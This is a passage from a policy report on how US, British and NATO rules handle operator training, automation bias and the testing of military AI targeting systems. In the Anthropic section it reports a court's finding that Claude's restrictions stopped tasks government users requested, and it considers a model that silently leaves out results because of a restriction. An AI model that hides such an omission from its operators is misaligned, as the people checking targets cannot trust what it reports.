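The training with the best experimental support exposes operators to the failures of the specific system they will use. American rules come fairly close to requiring this for weapons, but not for software that only proposes targets. The United States led the Political Declaration and later declined to endorse the 2026 REAIM text, but neither decision changed the orders its officers follow. The main order on autonomy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version.

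### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive covers both autonomous weapon systems and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Commanders and operators of either kind must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force, but the directive does not define "appropriate".

The armed services and the other Pentagon bodies that develop such weapons must certify that operators "have been trained" in the system's capabilities and in the doctrine and procedures for using it. They must also establish and periodically review training so that operators and commanders understand the capabilities and limitations of the system's autonomy under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it.

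That last phrase goes further than paragraph G of the Political Declaration. An operator who knows how often a classifier mislabels ordinary trucks may not know how often it mislabels trucks that an enemy has painted to fool it. Only the first duty involves a certificate, which covers operators but not commanders and attests that training took place. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado would have qualified for one. The directive never mentions automation bias or overreliance. It does list human error and "faulty human-machine interaction" among the causes of failure, and the services must minimise failures, so an official could use that requirement to justify testing crews for automation bias.

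The directive requires interfaces to be readily understandable to trained operators. They should show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take, report the system's status, and show how to switch functions on and off. Such an interface might have helped prevent the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003, when an order to make launchers ready caused a battery in automatic mode to fire. It would help less when the system gives a crew a wrong label, because the directive does not require the interface to display the system's confidence or the sensor data behind the label. The crew could still easily accept the mistake, even with a clear screen.

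Weapons must be tested in realistic operational conditions against an enemy who adapts. After the first round of tests, the services must test further changes to make sure that safety features still work. The directive requires periodic review of training but does not tie retraining to those changes, so a crew could use a new version of the software for months without being trained on it.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. At the second review, the officials must verify that the system, its interfaces, its doctrine and its training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgement. This is the directive's strongest requirement on operators, because someone has to show that the weapon and the training work together. A service could do that by planting errors and counting how many the crew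 caught, but the directive would not rule out using an exercise in which the system made no mistakes.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they engage equipment, not people. Patriot in its automatic mode would probably qualify for the second exemption. It would still need certified operators and realistic tests, but no senior official would have to verify that its crews' training had worked. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover operator certification.

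Outsiders cannot tell what evidence the reviewers accept. In September 2023, a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

### Software that recommends targets

The directive does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". It covers a function that points out possible targets when that function is part of a weapon, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes "cuing potential targets to operators". If the same function runs in a separate program and a staff officer passes its results to a pilot, the most natural reading is that the directive does not apply.

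| Kind of system | Must operators be certified and the system tested under the directive? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon outside the exceptions | Yes | Yes, twice |
| Supervised weapon that defends a base or ship against missiles | Yes | No |
| Weapon that engages only targets an operator has selected | Yes | No |
| Separate software that recommends targets | No | No |

Automation bias matters most for the software in the last row, but some rules do apply to the people who use it. The Pentagon's AI ethical principles, adopted in 2020, apply to its AI in general and call for relevant personnel to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology. However, nobody has to certify that a particular analyst meets this principle.

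The boundary is also open to argument, since the directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from a Pentagon dictionary, and a lawyer might say that targeting software connected to a launcher is part of the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, favours settling the matter by treating the software "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Doctrine and training would follow from the new definition. If a person still selected each target, the software would presumably count as semi-autonomous. Its operators would then need certificates and the software would need realistic tests, but it would not need senior review. This partly answers the objection that the change would slow everything down.

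Official statements obscure what Directive 3000.09 covers. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said in June 2026 that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not say this, and it permits weapons that engage targets without further human input, subject to review. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy, and the revised directive does not contain it either. The directive does not cover software that only recommends targets, where a human usually is in the loop.

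### A warning about overreliance in unpublished doctrine

The joint targeting doctrine covers this case because it sets out how American forces decide what to fire at, whatever tools they use. The Pentagon revised it in April 2026. The document is unclassified, but the latest edition available to the public dates from 2018, so the contents of the new one are known from a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

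According to that report, the military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". An appendix adds that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking or proactive communications", and commanders remain responsible for complying with the law of war whatever tool they use. This is closer to naming automation bias than anything in Directive 3000.09. But the warning about over-reliance doesn't cover the usual form of the problem, in which a person reviews a wrong output and approves it. An officer could conclude that assigning someone to look at the screen is enough to comply.

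The same document predicts less oversight of that kind. It contrasts today's systems, in which a human initiates actions, with future ones in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. It says that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". After decades of work on Patriot, Hawley doubted that any training could prepare people for monitoring. If the Pentagon moves in this direction, the warning about overreliance will apply to a harder task than the one operators have now.

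The doctrine also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions that AI enhances, but does not supply them. A Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg that the changes came from a multiyear process that drew on exercises and wargames. Those exercises could have produced data that the experimental literature lacks on how often staff accept wrong recommendations, but Bloomberg's report does not mention any.

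Some targeting specialists hope that more automation will catch errors. For instance, software could compare a proposed target with public maps and flag discrepancies for a person to examine. This would give the operator an independent source, which few of the remedies in the experiments did. Its weakness would be omission errors, because staff who come to expect the software to flag a school or a hospital may take the absence of a flag as evidence that neither is there.

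### The June 2026 order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year after that. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security.

A search found no updated directive, but this is only weak evidence that none exists, because the targeting doctrine changed without an announcement. If the Pentagon has issued an update, its contents are unknown.

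The memorandum requires the new directive to respect the chain of command and fit a policy of "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The same policy requires rigorous testing and reliable, controllable systems. Human judgement, the central idea of the 2023 directive, does not appear in the memorandum. The memorandum neither protects the existing training duties nor requires the Pentagon to remove them.

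It defines a system as controllable if there is an "ability to monitor the operation and outcomes" and to correct it. A weapon with a well-designed screen and a stop button could meet that definition even if its operator never noticed the system's mistakes. The change from "are understood" to "can be understood" in the Geneva draft involved the same distinction between being able to do something and actually doing it.

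A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that he was concerned a hurried update could shorten testing or limit the judgement of commanders and operators. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and included "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems" in the question. When NOTUS spoke to him the following week, he had not received an answer, which would have shown whether the Pentagon meant to close the gap in the directive.

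Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official and co-wrote the nine-country survey on automation bias, was less concerned. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it fields. He has a point, since no commander wants a weapon that fires on friendly aircraft, but the Army had the same interest before 2003 and still went to war with an identification system that had performed poorly in tests for years. Horowitz also thought Congress could usefully put the role of human judgement into law.

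The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed writing the senior review into statute in its draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027, as Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft would also require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

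The repository might be the most useful part of the bill for training. Instructors who want to plant realistic errors need to know which errors the system makes, and much of that knowledge probably now stays with the unit or supplier that discovered it. The repository would probably contain more false alarms than missed threats, because nobody can report a threat that went unnoticed and did no harm. The House committee's version deferred more to the Pentagon, asking it to consider many of the same issues in its own revision. Liang was unsure whether the Senate provisions would get through Congress, and their final form is unconfirmed.

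### General AI courses and qualification on one system

The Pentagon's plans for AI include a good deal of general instruction about the technology but, outside weapons, much less training on the specific systems operators will use. Military pilots, by comparison, study aerodynamics and must also qualify on the type of aircraft they fly.

Congress ordered a strategy for AI education in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020, and the Pentagon produced one that year. The strategy divided the workforce by role, with people who only use AI as one group, and set out what each group should learn. The Pentagon's 2022 responsible AI pathway dealt more directly with operators' trust in AI, treating it as something that training and testing have to justify. Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to follow that pathway.

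The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2023 that the Pentagon had not fully defined or identified its AI workforce, and recommended that the department assign responsibility for doing so. The recommendation's current status is unconfirmed. The report covered workforce planning, not automation bias, but a service that does not know who works with AI will also struggle to identify who still needs training.

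The June 2026 memorandum added an AI curriculum for national security, due by 3 October. The White House wants it to train relevant personnel to use AI systems "in accordance with applicable guidance" and to keep them informed about the capabilities and limitations of the most advanced AI. The first aim could mean practice on a particular system or a course on the rules, while the second is general literacy. Because the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies will share the curriculum, it will almost certainly emphasize what their many systems have in common.

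General courses suit GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models, better than they suit a targeting system. The platform is meant for three million military and civilian personnel, who may use the same model to draft an email or summarise an intelligence report, so they cannot all be qualified on a single task. But if knowledge does cause the rise in Horowitz and Kahn's curve, a short introduction could make many of these users more willing to accept a wrong answer. The Pentagon could reduce that risk by requiring a separate qualification for the few uses where a mistake could kill someone.

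Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data and other intelligence to help staff find targets, is an obvious candidate for such a qualification. It is unconfirmed whether users of Maven or GenAI.mil must complete a course before getting access, and whether any such course tests them with wrong outputs.

Two other plans could affect how much expertise operators build up. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its scattered drone programmes, and aims to have an initial version working by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the services were to receive direction on career fields for robotics by 4 December 2026. Hawley complained that Patriot soldiers moved on before they became proficient, and a dedicated career could keep them in the job for longer. None of the milestones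 Vincent lists sets a proficiency standard, so the benefit depends on how the services use the extra years.

The other plan, in the Senate's draft defence act, would have the Pentagon assess the effect of AI "on the maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills". In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than beginners. If soldiers who always work with AI never become comparably skilled at identifying vehicles or aircraft themselves, they will be less able to challenge the AI.

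### Buying AI at speed

The GAO reported in 2023 that the Pentagon also lacked department-wide guidance on acquiring AI, and recommended that it issue some. Whether the department has fully done so is unconfirmed. Later in 2023, the Pentagon released its Responsible AI Toolkit, an online resource that helps project teams identify risks and check their work against the ethical principles. The toolkit gave buyers a structured way to ask what a system is for and how it can fail, but a team could work through it without measuring how operators behaved.

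The priority changed on 9 January 2026, when Hegseth's strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026) ordered the military to become an "AI-first" force. It also told the Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs much of the Pentagon's AI work, to bring all existing AI guidance into line. The memorandum does not mention the toolkit, so the toolkit's standing is unclear.

Hegseth argues in the memorandum that military AI is a race in which "speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Commercial models improve quickly, he argues, and American forces should not be using versions that are months or years old. This is a serious argument from the operator's side too, because a newer model may make fewer mistakes, and a department that can replace software in a month can also repair a known fault in a month.

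The memorandum contains very little about operators. Its paragraph on talent covers hiring technical staff and calls for a plan from each part of the department for hiring and developing AI talent. The effects on training and testing described below are inferences from the memorandum's provisions, not documented results.

A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive "non-statutory requirements", which are set by the Pentagon rather than by Congress. The memorandum lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the possible blockers. Operator certification under Directive 3000.09 is a Pentagon requirement, so the board appears able to waive it. The directive allows only the deputy secretary to waive the senior review, and the memorandum does not specify whether this restriction or the board's waiver authority would prevail. The memorandum also does not require the board to publish its decisions.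 The board could not waive the senior review if it were written into statute, as the Senate committee proposed.

The memorandum also sets a target of deploying the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. That is probably enough time for a supplier to run automated tests, but it seems too short for a service to also find the new model's typical mistakes in its own tasks, build them into exercises and train its crews on them. An operator who had learned to doubt one version's labels in fog might keep doing so after an update had fixed that fault and introduced another. For autonomous weapons, the target could conflict with Directive 3000.09, which requires a new senior review when a system's algorithms change so much that the existing approval no longer covers them. No such requirement applies to software that only recommends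 targets.

The Pentagon could reduce this conflict by running the new model alongside the old one for a few weeks and teaching crews where their outputs differ. The memorandum neither requires nor forbids this.

Its measures of success may matter as much as its deadlines. The Chief Digital and AI Office is to track how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions, and which systems keep their funding will depend largely on these figures. Unless the measure of mission impact also counts mistakes, a unit that approves every recommendation would score well on usage, while one that stops to check would look slow. Exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI face a review of their resources. This encourages crews to practise with the systems they will use, but it discourages exercises without AI, which could help crews maintain their own skill and let the Pentagon learn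 how often they err unaided.

Another part of the memorandum could help instructors. It sets up several projects, including Ender's Foundry, which is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation. Instructors need a good simulator to expose crews safely to false labels and missed threats. The project's stated aim is to stay ahead of adversaries who use AI, and the memorandum does not mention training crews to catch their own system's errors.

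### What suppliers have to disclose

The January memorandum requires every Pentagon contract for AI services to allow "any lawful use" within 180 days, a deadline that passed in early July 2026. The clause stops suppliers from imposing their own restrictions on lawful military uses. A program office can still limit a system to the tasks for which it has been tested, and the Pentagon's ethical principles, as quoted in Directive 3000.09, require "explicit, well-defined uses".

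The clause could still weaken the documentation that reaches operators, though this too is an inference. When a supplier forbids a use because its model performs badly at it, the restriction also serves as a warning. A supplier that must permit every lawful use has less reason to write that warning down. A buyer could fix this by adding a clause that requires the supplier to list tested uses and known failures.

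The memorandum does require programme managers to obtain interfaces and documentation "sufficient for third-party integration without prime contractor support". This material shows engineers how to connect or replace a component, but it need not include guidance for soldiers on when the component is likely to be wrong.

The June memorandum contains a more useful rule, although it is meant to stop suppliers from interfering with military systems. Contracts or other measures must ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, materially modify an AI system that personnel depend on. If the office that approves a change also tells instructors, crews could learn about it before they encounter it in use.

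The Pentagon already has a strict rule about AI output for its software teams. An instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 treats AI-generated code as unverified input and requires a human to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A reviewer may still approve code without checking it properly, much as medical students accepted wrong alerts. But treating output as unverified until someone checks it is the right starting point. We found no equally clear published rule for analysts who receive targets from a machine.

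A policy meant to speed up fielding can still take training into account. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum to field defences against drones faster. It calls for legal reviews within ten days and bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memorandum counts delivery of the equipment as success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely, which depends partly on training. The memorandum covers only counter-drone systems, but the January strategy could include the same condition without changing any of its deadlines.

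### Two meanings of reliability in the Anthropic case

The "any lawful use" policy led to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use the models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which shut it out of military contracts.

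A federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the court noted that restrictions in Claude had already stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested, and that a defence system might "fail to engage". The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had aimed the statute at threats such as foreign sabotage, not at an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. In August, a judge in California had struck down a parallel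 designation under a different law, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its views.

Anthropic was concerned that a model might act wrongly, while the Pentagon was concerned that a model might not act when ordered. The court ruled on whether the Pentagon's concern justified the designation, but did not decide whether current models are accurate enough to select targets on their own.

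Operators need different training for refusals and for wrong labels. A refusal is usually visible, so the crew needs a fallback and enough skill to carry on without the system. A wrong label looks like a right one, so the crew has to find it by checking. The hardest case would be a model that leaves something out because of a restriction and doesn't report it, since the operator would see only an empty screen. The Pentagon's remedy, removing the suppliers' restrictions, addresses refusals but not wrong labels. The safeguards against wrong labels are the Pentagon's own testing and the judgement of the person who approves the strike.

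### Cuts to the office that tests weapons in realistic conditions

Much of that testing depends on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office sets standards for trials under realistic conditions and judges the results. Under Directive 3000.09, the office oversees the standards for testing autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, approves the test plans for major programmes, and decides what data the services collect after fielding. Its tests can also reveal poor training, as those of new Patriot software did when Michael Gilmore was director.

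The Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang. The services would still run their own tests, and the Pentagon can argue that trials should take place closer to the units that use the equipment. But the services also want the weapons, and they write the training that a realistic test might show to be inadequate. The Senate committee's draft would give the same office a statutory duty to ensure that autonomous weapons work as expected against an adaptive enemy. If Congress accepted the budget request, the office would have to do this with a third of its former funding.

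## The United Kingdom and NATO: training and purchasing rules

Britain's main rule on military AI covers the kind of software that the American directive on autonomous weapons leaves out. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a UK Ministry of Defence Joint Service Publication known as JSP 936, applies to decision-support systems and to software that identifies objects in surveillance images, whether or not they are part of a weapon. It also covers language models in personnel work, but not search engines or low-risk office tools. A British analyst who passes a machine's suggested target to a pilot therefore works under detailed rules, while an American analyst doing the same job has little beyond general ethical principles and a warning in unpublished doctrine.

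The edition described here is version 1.1, from November 2024. The ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years, but it is unconfirmed whether a newer edition exists.

### Compulsory and advisory clauses

In JSP 936, "must" marks a compulsory action, and "should" marks good practice that staff ought to apply as far as possible. Most duties to test a system are compulsory, but several clauses directly about automation bias are advisory.

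Even the compulsory clauses are somewhat flexible. The covering note describes the directive as "the aiming point or ideal end state", because the ministry was still developing many of the supporting tools. A team that cannot meet a requirement must assess the extra risk and plan how to comply later. This is a sensible way to introduce a demanding policy, but outsiders cannot tell from the directive which requirements a particular project has met.

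Each of the ministry's main organisations, such as the Army, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to make sure that its AI projects have proper assurance. The organisation's board must send an annual statement, backed by auditable evidence, to the second permanent under-secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials. A separate nominated person must ensure that everyone who works with AI has suitable qualifications and experience. That person has little to measure operators' competence against, because the ministry had no set competency profiles for AI roles when it published the directive.

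JSP 936 describes calibrated reliance in its paragraphs on training, though it does not use the term "automation bias". Its principle on bias deals with skewed data and with prejudices that designers pass on to a system. The training is for both operators and the people who decide whether to employ a system, and is meant to help them "calibrate their trust in the system under different use cases and conditions". JSP 936 also calls it essential to train with edge cases that "stress the human machine team" and make it fall back on other ways of working.

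Of the commitments and rules discussed so far, this comes closest to the training that experiments support, in which operators experience the failures of their own system. But it uses the word "essential" rather than "must" or "should", and the next paragraph says only that an analysis of training needs "should" consider users' trust, so a team could treat the whole subject as advisory. Also, a crew that falls back on manual methods has already noticed a problem. Operators need practice with wrong labels that look right, and with targets that the system misses without warning.

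Other clauses of JSP 936 fill gaps in the Political Declaration. Paragraph G of the Declaration does not define sufficient understanding, whereas JSP 936 requires a team to identify each group that deals with a system and work out how much understanding that group needs. Documents and images produced with AI must carry a statement that AI was used, which would warn an officer that software helped to write an intelligence summary. When a system gives advice, the team should identify other sources of information. Skitka concluded that the students in her simulator followed wrong advice mainly because they did not look at such sources, which is a good reason to make this clause compulsory.

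### A target-recognition tool from requirement to fielding

Suppose the British Army wants a tool that labels vehicles in drone images as military or civilian. The duties in this example come from JSP 936.

The project team must first assess the ethical risk. The Army can approve a minor or moderate risk itself. A major risk goes to a defence-wide body, and a severe or critical risk goes to the second permanent under-secretary or, in exceptional cases, to ministers.

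The rating depends on the residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards "are in place and working as intended". If the main safeguard is an analyst who checks every label, the team may rate the tool as moderate on the assumption that the analyst will catch its mistakes. Automation bias makes that assumption unsafe, so the Army could approve a tool that ministers should have seen. Senior leaders must keep evidence for their decisions on risk, but JSP 936 does not specify that this evidence should include a measurement of how well analysts check labels.

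The team must then define the conditions in which the tool will be used, such as terrain and weather. It must also identify the users, analyse which tasks fall to people and which to the AI, and write human factors requirements (how well people can work with the equipment) with acceptance criteria. The criteria could require trained analysts to catch at least 80% of wrong labels while rejecting no more than 5% of correct ones, but the team could instead choose criteria that cover only the screen layout. The ministry's standard human factors process, which the team must follow, does not specifically address AI.

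JSP 936 allows a team to argue that an AI system poses no greater risk than the people or technology it replaces. If analysts working alone mislabel 12 vehicles in 100 and the tool mislabels 10, the tool passes. Neither figure measures how many mistakes analysts make when they use the tool. They might make fewer than 10 by correcting some of its errors, or more than 10 by rejecting correct labels.

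The supplier must show that it is competent to deliver the tool and must justify its use of any third-party software. The model must come with enough information for people to use it with its risks in mind. This information should include the model's known errors and weaknesses, and the contract should address users' need to understand the AI, but neither is mandatory. Instructors could use the known errors and weaknesses to plant realistic mistakes in exercises. Commercial secrecy could limit what users are told, because teams must take intellectual property into account when they explain a system to them.

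Testing must cover the whole range of intended conditions, including realistic edge cases, and show that the tool behaves safely outside that range. Users must take part in the tests. A good trial would compare analysts' errors with and without the tool, but JSP 936 does not explicitly require this.

When the tool reaches a unit, analysts must receive training and supervision until they are competent, and the officer who takes over responsibility must understand and accept the risk. The unit must monitor the tool's performance and check that conditions stay within the approved range, so a move from desert to snow-covered towns ought to prompt a review. For important or risky decisions, an expert should also check the output. Students in one experiment by Skitka's team did no better with a second crew member, so the expert might help more by judging the image before seeing the tool's label.

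After an update, the team must test whether the tool has kept its old abilities and gained new ones. Users must again take part in the testing, but it will probably involve only a few of them. No clause explicitly requires the others to retrain before they use the new version, although their leaders have a general duty to keep them competent.

### Evidence of implementation

The ministry issued JSP 936 internally before publishing it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record that defence organisations were then still nominating their accountable officers. The minutes also include a question about how the process for urgent purchases might have to change for AI. Whether the ministry has changed it is unconfirmed. Urgent purchases leave the least time for training, so an exception for them could matter a great deal in a war.

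By October 2025, 17 organisations had a responsible officer, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), which summarises their annual statements. They include the Army, Navy, Air Force and the Oil and Pipeline Agency. The ministry names the organisations but not the officers. It says its implementation of responsible AI is at "a formative stage".

Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. Some of the others may have had little need for it, since a minority reported not yet using AI. But an ethics course differs from practice with a system that makes mistakes, and the report's training section gives no figures for how many operators had trained on a particular system or how they performed.

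It describes how some organisations have appointed responsible AI officers at working level, who pass on guidance and can report incidents involving AI. If those reports reached the people who design exercises, crews could practise with errors that other units had already encountered.

The ministry wrote this assessment of itself, and no independent audit has come to light. Parliament has examined military AI, but too early to judge how well the directive worked. A House of Lords committee urged the government to "proceed with caution" on AI in weapons, and *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* appeared in February 2024, nine months before the ministry published JSP 936. According to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*, the committee wanted proper democratic oversight, and the government replied that caution was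 already embedded in its approach. The House of Commons Defence Committee reported on AI expertise in January 2025, two months after the directive was published.

In *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, outside researchers Cockburn and Farrow (2026) examine the practical difficulties of applying JSP 936. In *Britain's military AI revolution*, written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) argues that secrecy, reliance on contractors and weak safeguards put human control in doubt.

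The Asgard targeting programme will test the directive on systems much like the invented vehicle classifier. Computer Weekly reported that in January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies that will develop decision-support software for the programme over four years. The ministry wants Asgard to help forces find and strike targets faster and at greater distances. This may save soldiers' lives, but it may also leave analysts less time to check each target. It is unconfirmed whether the contracts require suppliers to show that crews can catch the software's mistakes.

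### The report that Britain may let AI select targets

In late May 2026 the Financial Times reported that British defence officials were considering lifting requirements that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). A fuller Greek-language account, in.gr's *Το αμφιλεγόμενο σχέδιο του βρετανικού στρατού για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), attributes the idea to Al Carns, the armed forces minister. Carns said it had to be possible to take the human out of the process when necessary, because Britain's adversaries would not observe the same limits.

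Carns also told the newspaper that his position did not contradict government policy, and the policy's wording partly supports him. Since 2022 it has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which does not clearly mean that a person must choose each target. Carns added that some British missile systems could already find and engage targets with limited human intervention.

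The report is therefore good evidence that a minister wanted to keep the option open, but not that Britain had decided to use it. In October, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) wrote in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that the new government had strengthened its commitment to its ambitions for AI. It is unconfirmed whether that government has relaxed the policy on targeting.

If a weapon fired before anyone saw its choice of target, training would have to focus less on spotting wrong labels and more on predicting where the weapon will make mistakes. JSP 936's training paragraphs already extend to people who decide whether to use a system, but its advice to have an expert check important outputs would then be of little use.

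### Where a buyer can secure operator understanding

Many of the decisions that determine how well operators can understand a system are made before they use it. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Goussac and Boulanin (2026) point out that buyers often settle questions about interfaces, upgrades, technical support and training during procurement. In a notice for a side event at the Geneva talks, SIPRI (2026) likewise described procurement as the phase in which states specify how humans and machines will interact.

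Goussac and Boulanin divide a typical purchase into six phases:

- assessing the operational need
- specifying technical requirements
- exploring suppliers and inviting tenders
- evaluating bids and choosing one
- managing the contract and delivery
- reviewing the result

With AI these phases often overlap and repeat, because the supplier keeps changing the software.

They argue that a buyer should turn its principles into "explicit, testable and contractable requirements" before inviting tenders, because safeguards are difficult to add later. They also want states to publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates and testing protocols. They do not explain how to do this for operator training. The middle column of the table is inferred from their argument and the experiments described earlier.

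| Stage | What a buyer could ask for | Position under JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Limits on how many wrong labels trained crews accept and how many correct ones they reject | Acceptance criteria for human factors are compulsory, but the project chooses them |
| Tender | Results from trials with operators, as well as the model's accuracy | Evidence of the supplier's competence is compulsory |
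| Acceptance tests | Planted errors, including missed targets, and a comparison with unaided crews | User involvement is compulsory; counting users' errors is not |
| Documentation | Known errors, described in terms that instructors can use | Relevant information on the model is compulsory; including its known errors is advisory |
| Training package | A simulator that can produce false and missing labels | Training is compulsory; JSP 936 does not specify a simulator |
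| Updates | Advance notice of changes, and retraining before use | Retesting the system is compulsory; there is no explicit duty to retrain operators |

If the ministry specifies at the requirements stage that crews must catch planted errors, bidders have a reason to design an interface that helps crews do so. If it specifies only the model's accuracy, a bidder that spends money on the interface may lose to a bidder with a lower price. The ministry could still order a simulator after signing the contract, but it would then be negotiating with a single supplier.

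Goussac and Boulanin also insist that states need to be able to test suppliers' claims independently. Britain has begun to build this capacity. In November 2025 it launched a pilot called the AI Model Arena, which compares AI models on performance, reliability, robustness and security. The pilot does not test how well crews work with the models.

Retraining matters more as Britain changes how it buys military systems. Its Integrated Procurement Model, adopted in 2024, sets a maximum of three years for digital programmes and five for equipment. The ministry aims to field a basic version quickly and then improve it. Operators can therefore report faults while engineers can still fix them, but they must also learn each new version. Goussac and Boulanin note that the model contains no explanation of how the ministry will apply its responsible AI commitments to these purchases.

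Officials might object that trials with crews would slow procurement. Goussac and Boulanin argue that clear expectations can save time, because suppliers can design for them from the start and spend less time answering questions. That is plausible for documentation, which a supplier can prepare alongside the software, but less convincing for crew trials, because an army at war may have few crews to spare. They drew on policy documents, interviews and a closed workshop, and did not measure the time saved. They also acknowledge that it is still hard to establish how states apply their commitments when they speed up procurement.

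### NATO's principles and certification

NATO adopted six Principles of Responsible Use in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The last concerns unintended bias in AI systems and their data, so it does not cover an operator who accepts a wrong label. When NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024, it kept the principles and gave more attention to testing.

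Goussac and Boulanin interpret national and international frameworks, including NATO's, as requiring that relevant personnel adequately understand military AI. They add, more tentatively, that this seems to include training to mitigate automation bias. This is a generous reading of NATO's principles, which focus on making systems understandable rather than on checking that operators understand them.

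Certification could make the principles more specific. In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence reported that NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI, and that the results would inform later versions of JSP 936. A shared standard would help an alliance whose members use one another's systems. It would be more useful for training if suppliers had to provide results from crews, because every member that buys a system could build its training on them. A standard that covers only the software could allow a system to be certified before any operator had tried it. It is unconfirmed whether the board has completed the standard.

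### NATO's purchase of Maven Smart System

In March 2025 NATO bought a version of the targeting software Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir for use in Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs NATO's military operations. NATO said the purchase was one of the fastest in its history, taking six months from outlining the requirement to acquiring the system. It expected to start using the system within about 30 days of announcing the deal in April.

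Six months is remarkably fast when traditional defence purchases can take decades, but that speed does not show that NATO neglected training. The American armed forces already used Maven, so NATO could have asked them which mistakes the system makes and how American staff learned to catch them. Buying an existing product also lets instructors start work before the contract is signed. But unless NATO had begun earlier, 30 days would be very little time to prepare exercises with planted errors and put staff through them.

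It is unconfirmed what training NATO's users receive or whether any course tests them with wrong or missing outputs. Following the same stages of procurement, a member of parliament in an allied country could ask whether NATO's requirement mentioned operators' errors, whether staff took part in acceptance tests, and whether Palantir supplied a list of known faults. Retraining deserves particular attention because a supplier that delivers AI as a continuing service can update the software many times during one officer's posting to a headquarters.

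Britain's own rules may have required the ministry to assess how well British officers who use Maven at a NATO headquarters understand it. Under JSP 936, when the United Kingdom uses AI that another country developed, the responsible British officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy. The ministry also undertakes to apply the British legal and ethical framework to any AI capability it uses abroad. The directive does not make clear whether these clauses still apply when NATO is the buyer and British staff are only some of the users.

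## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

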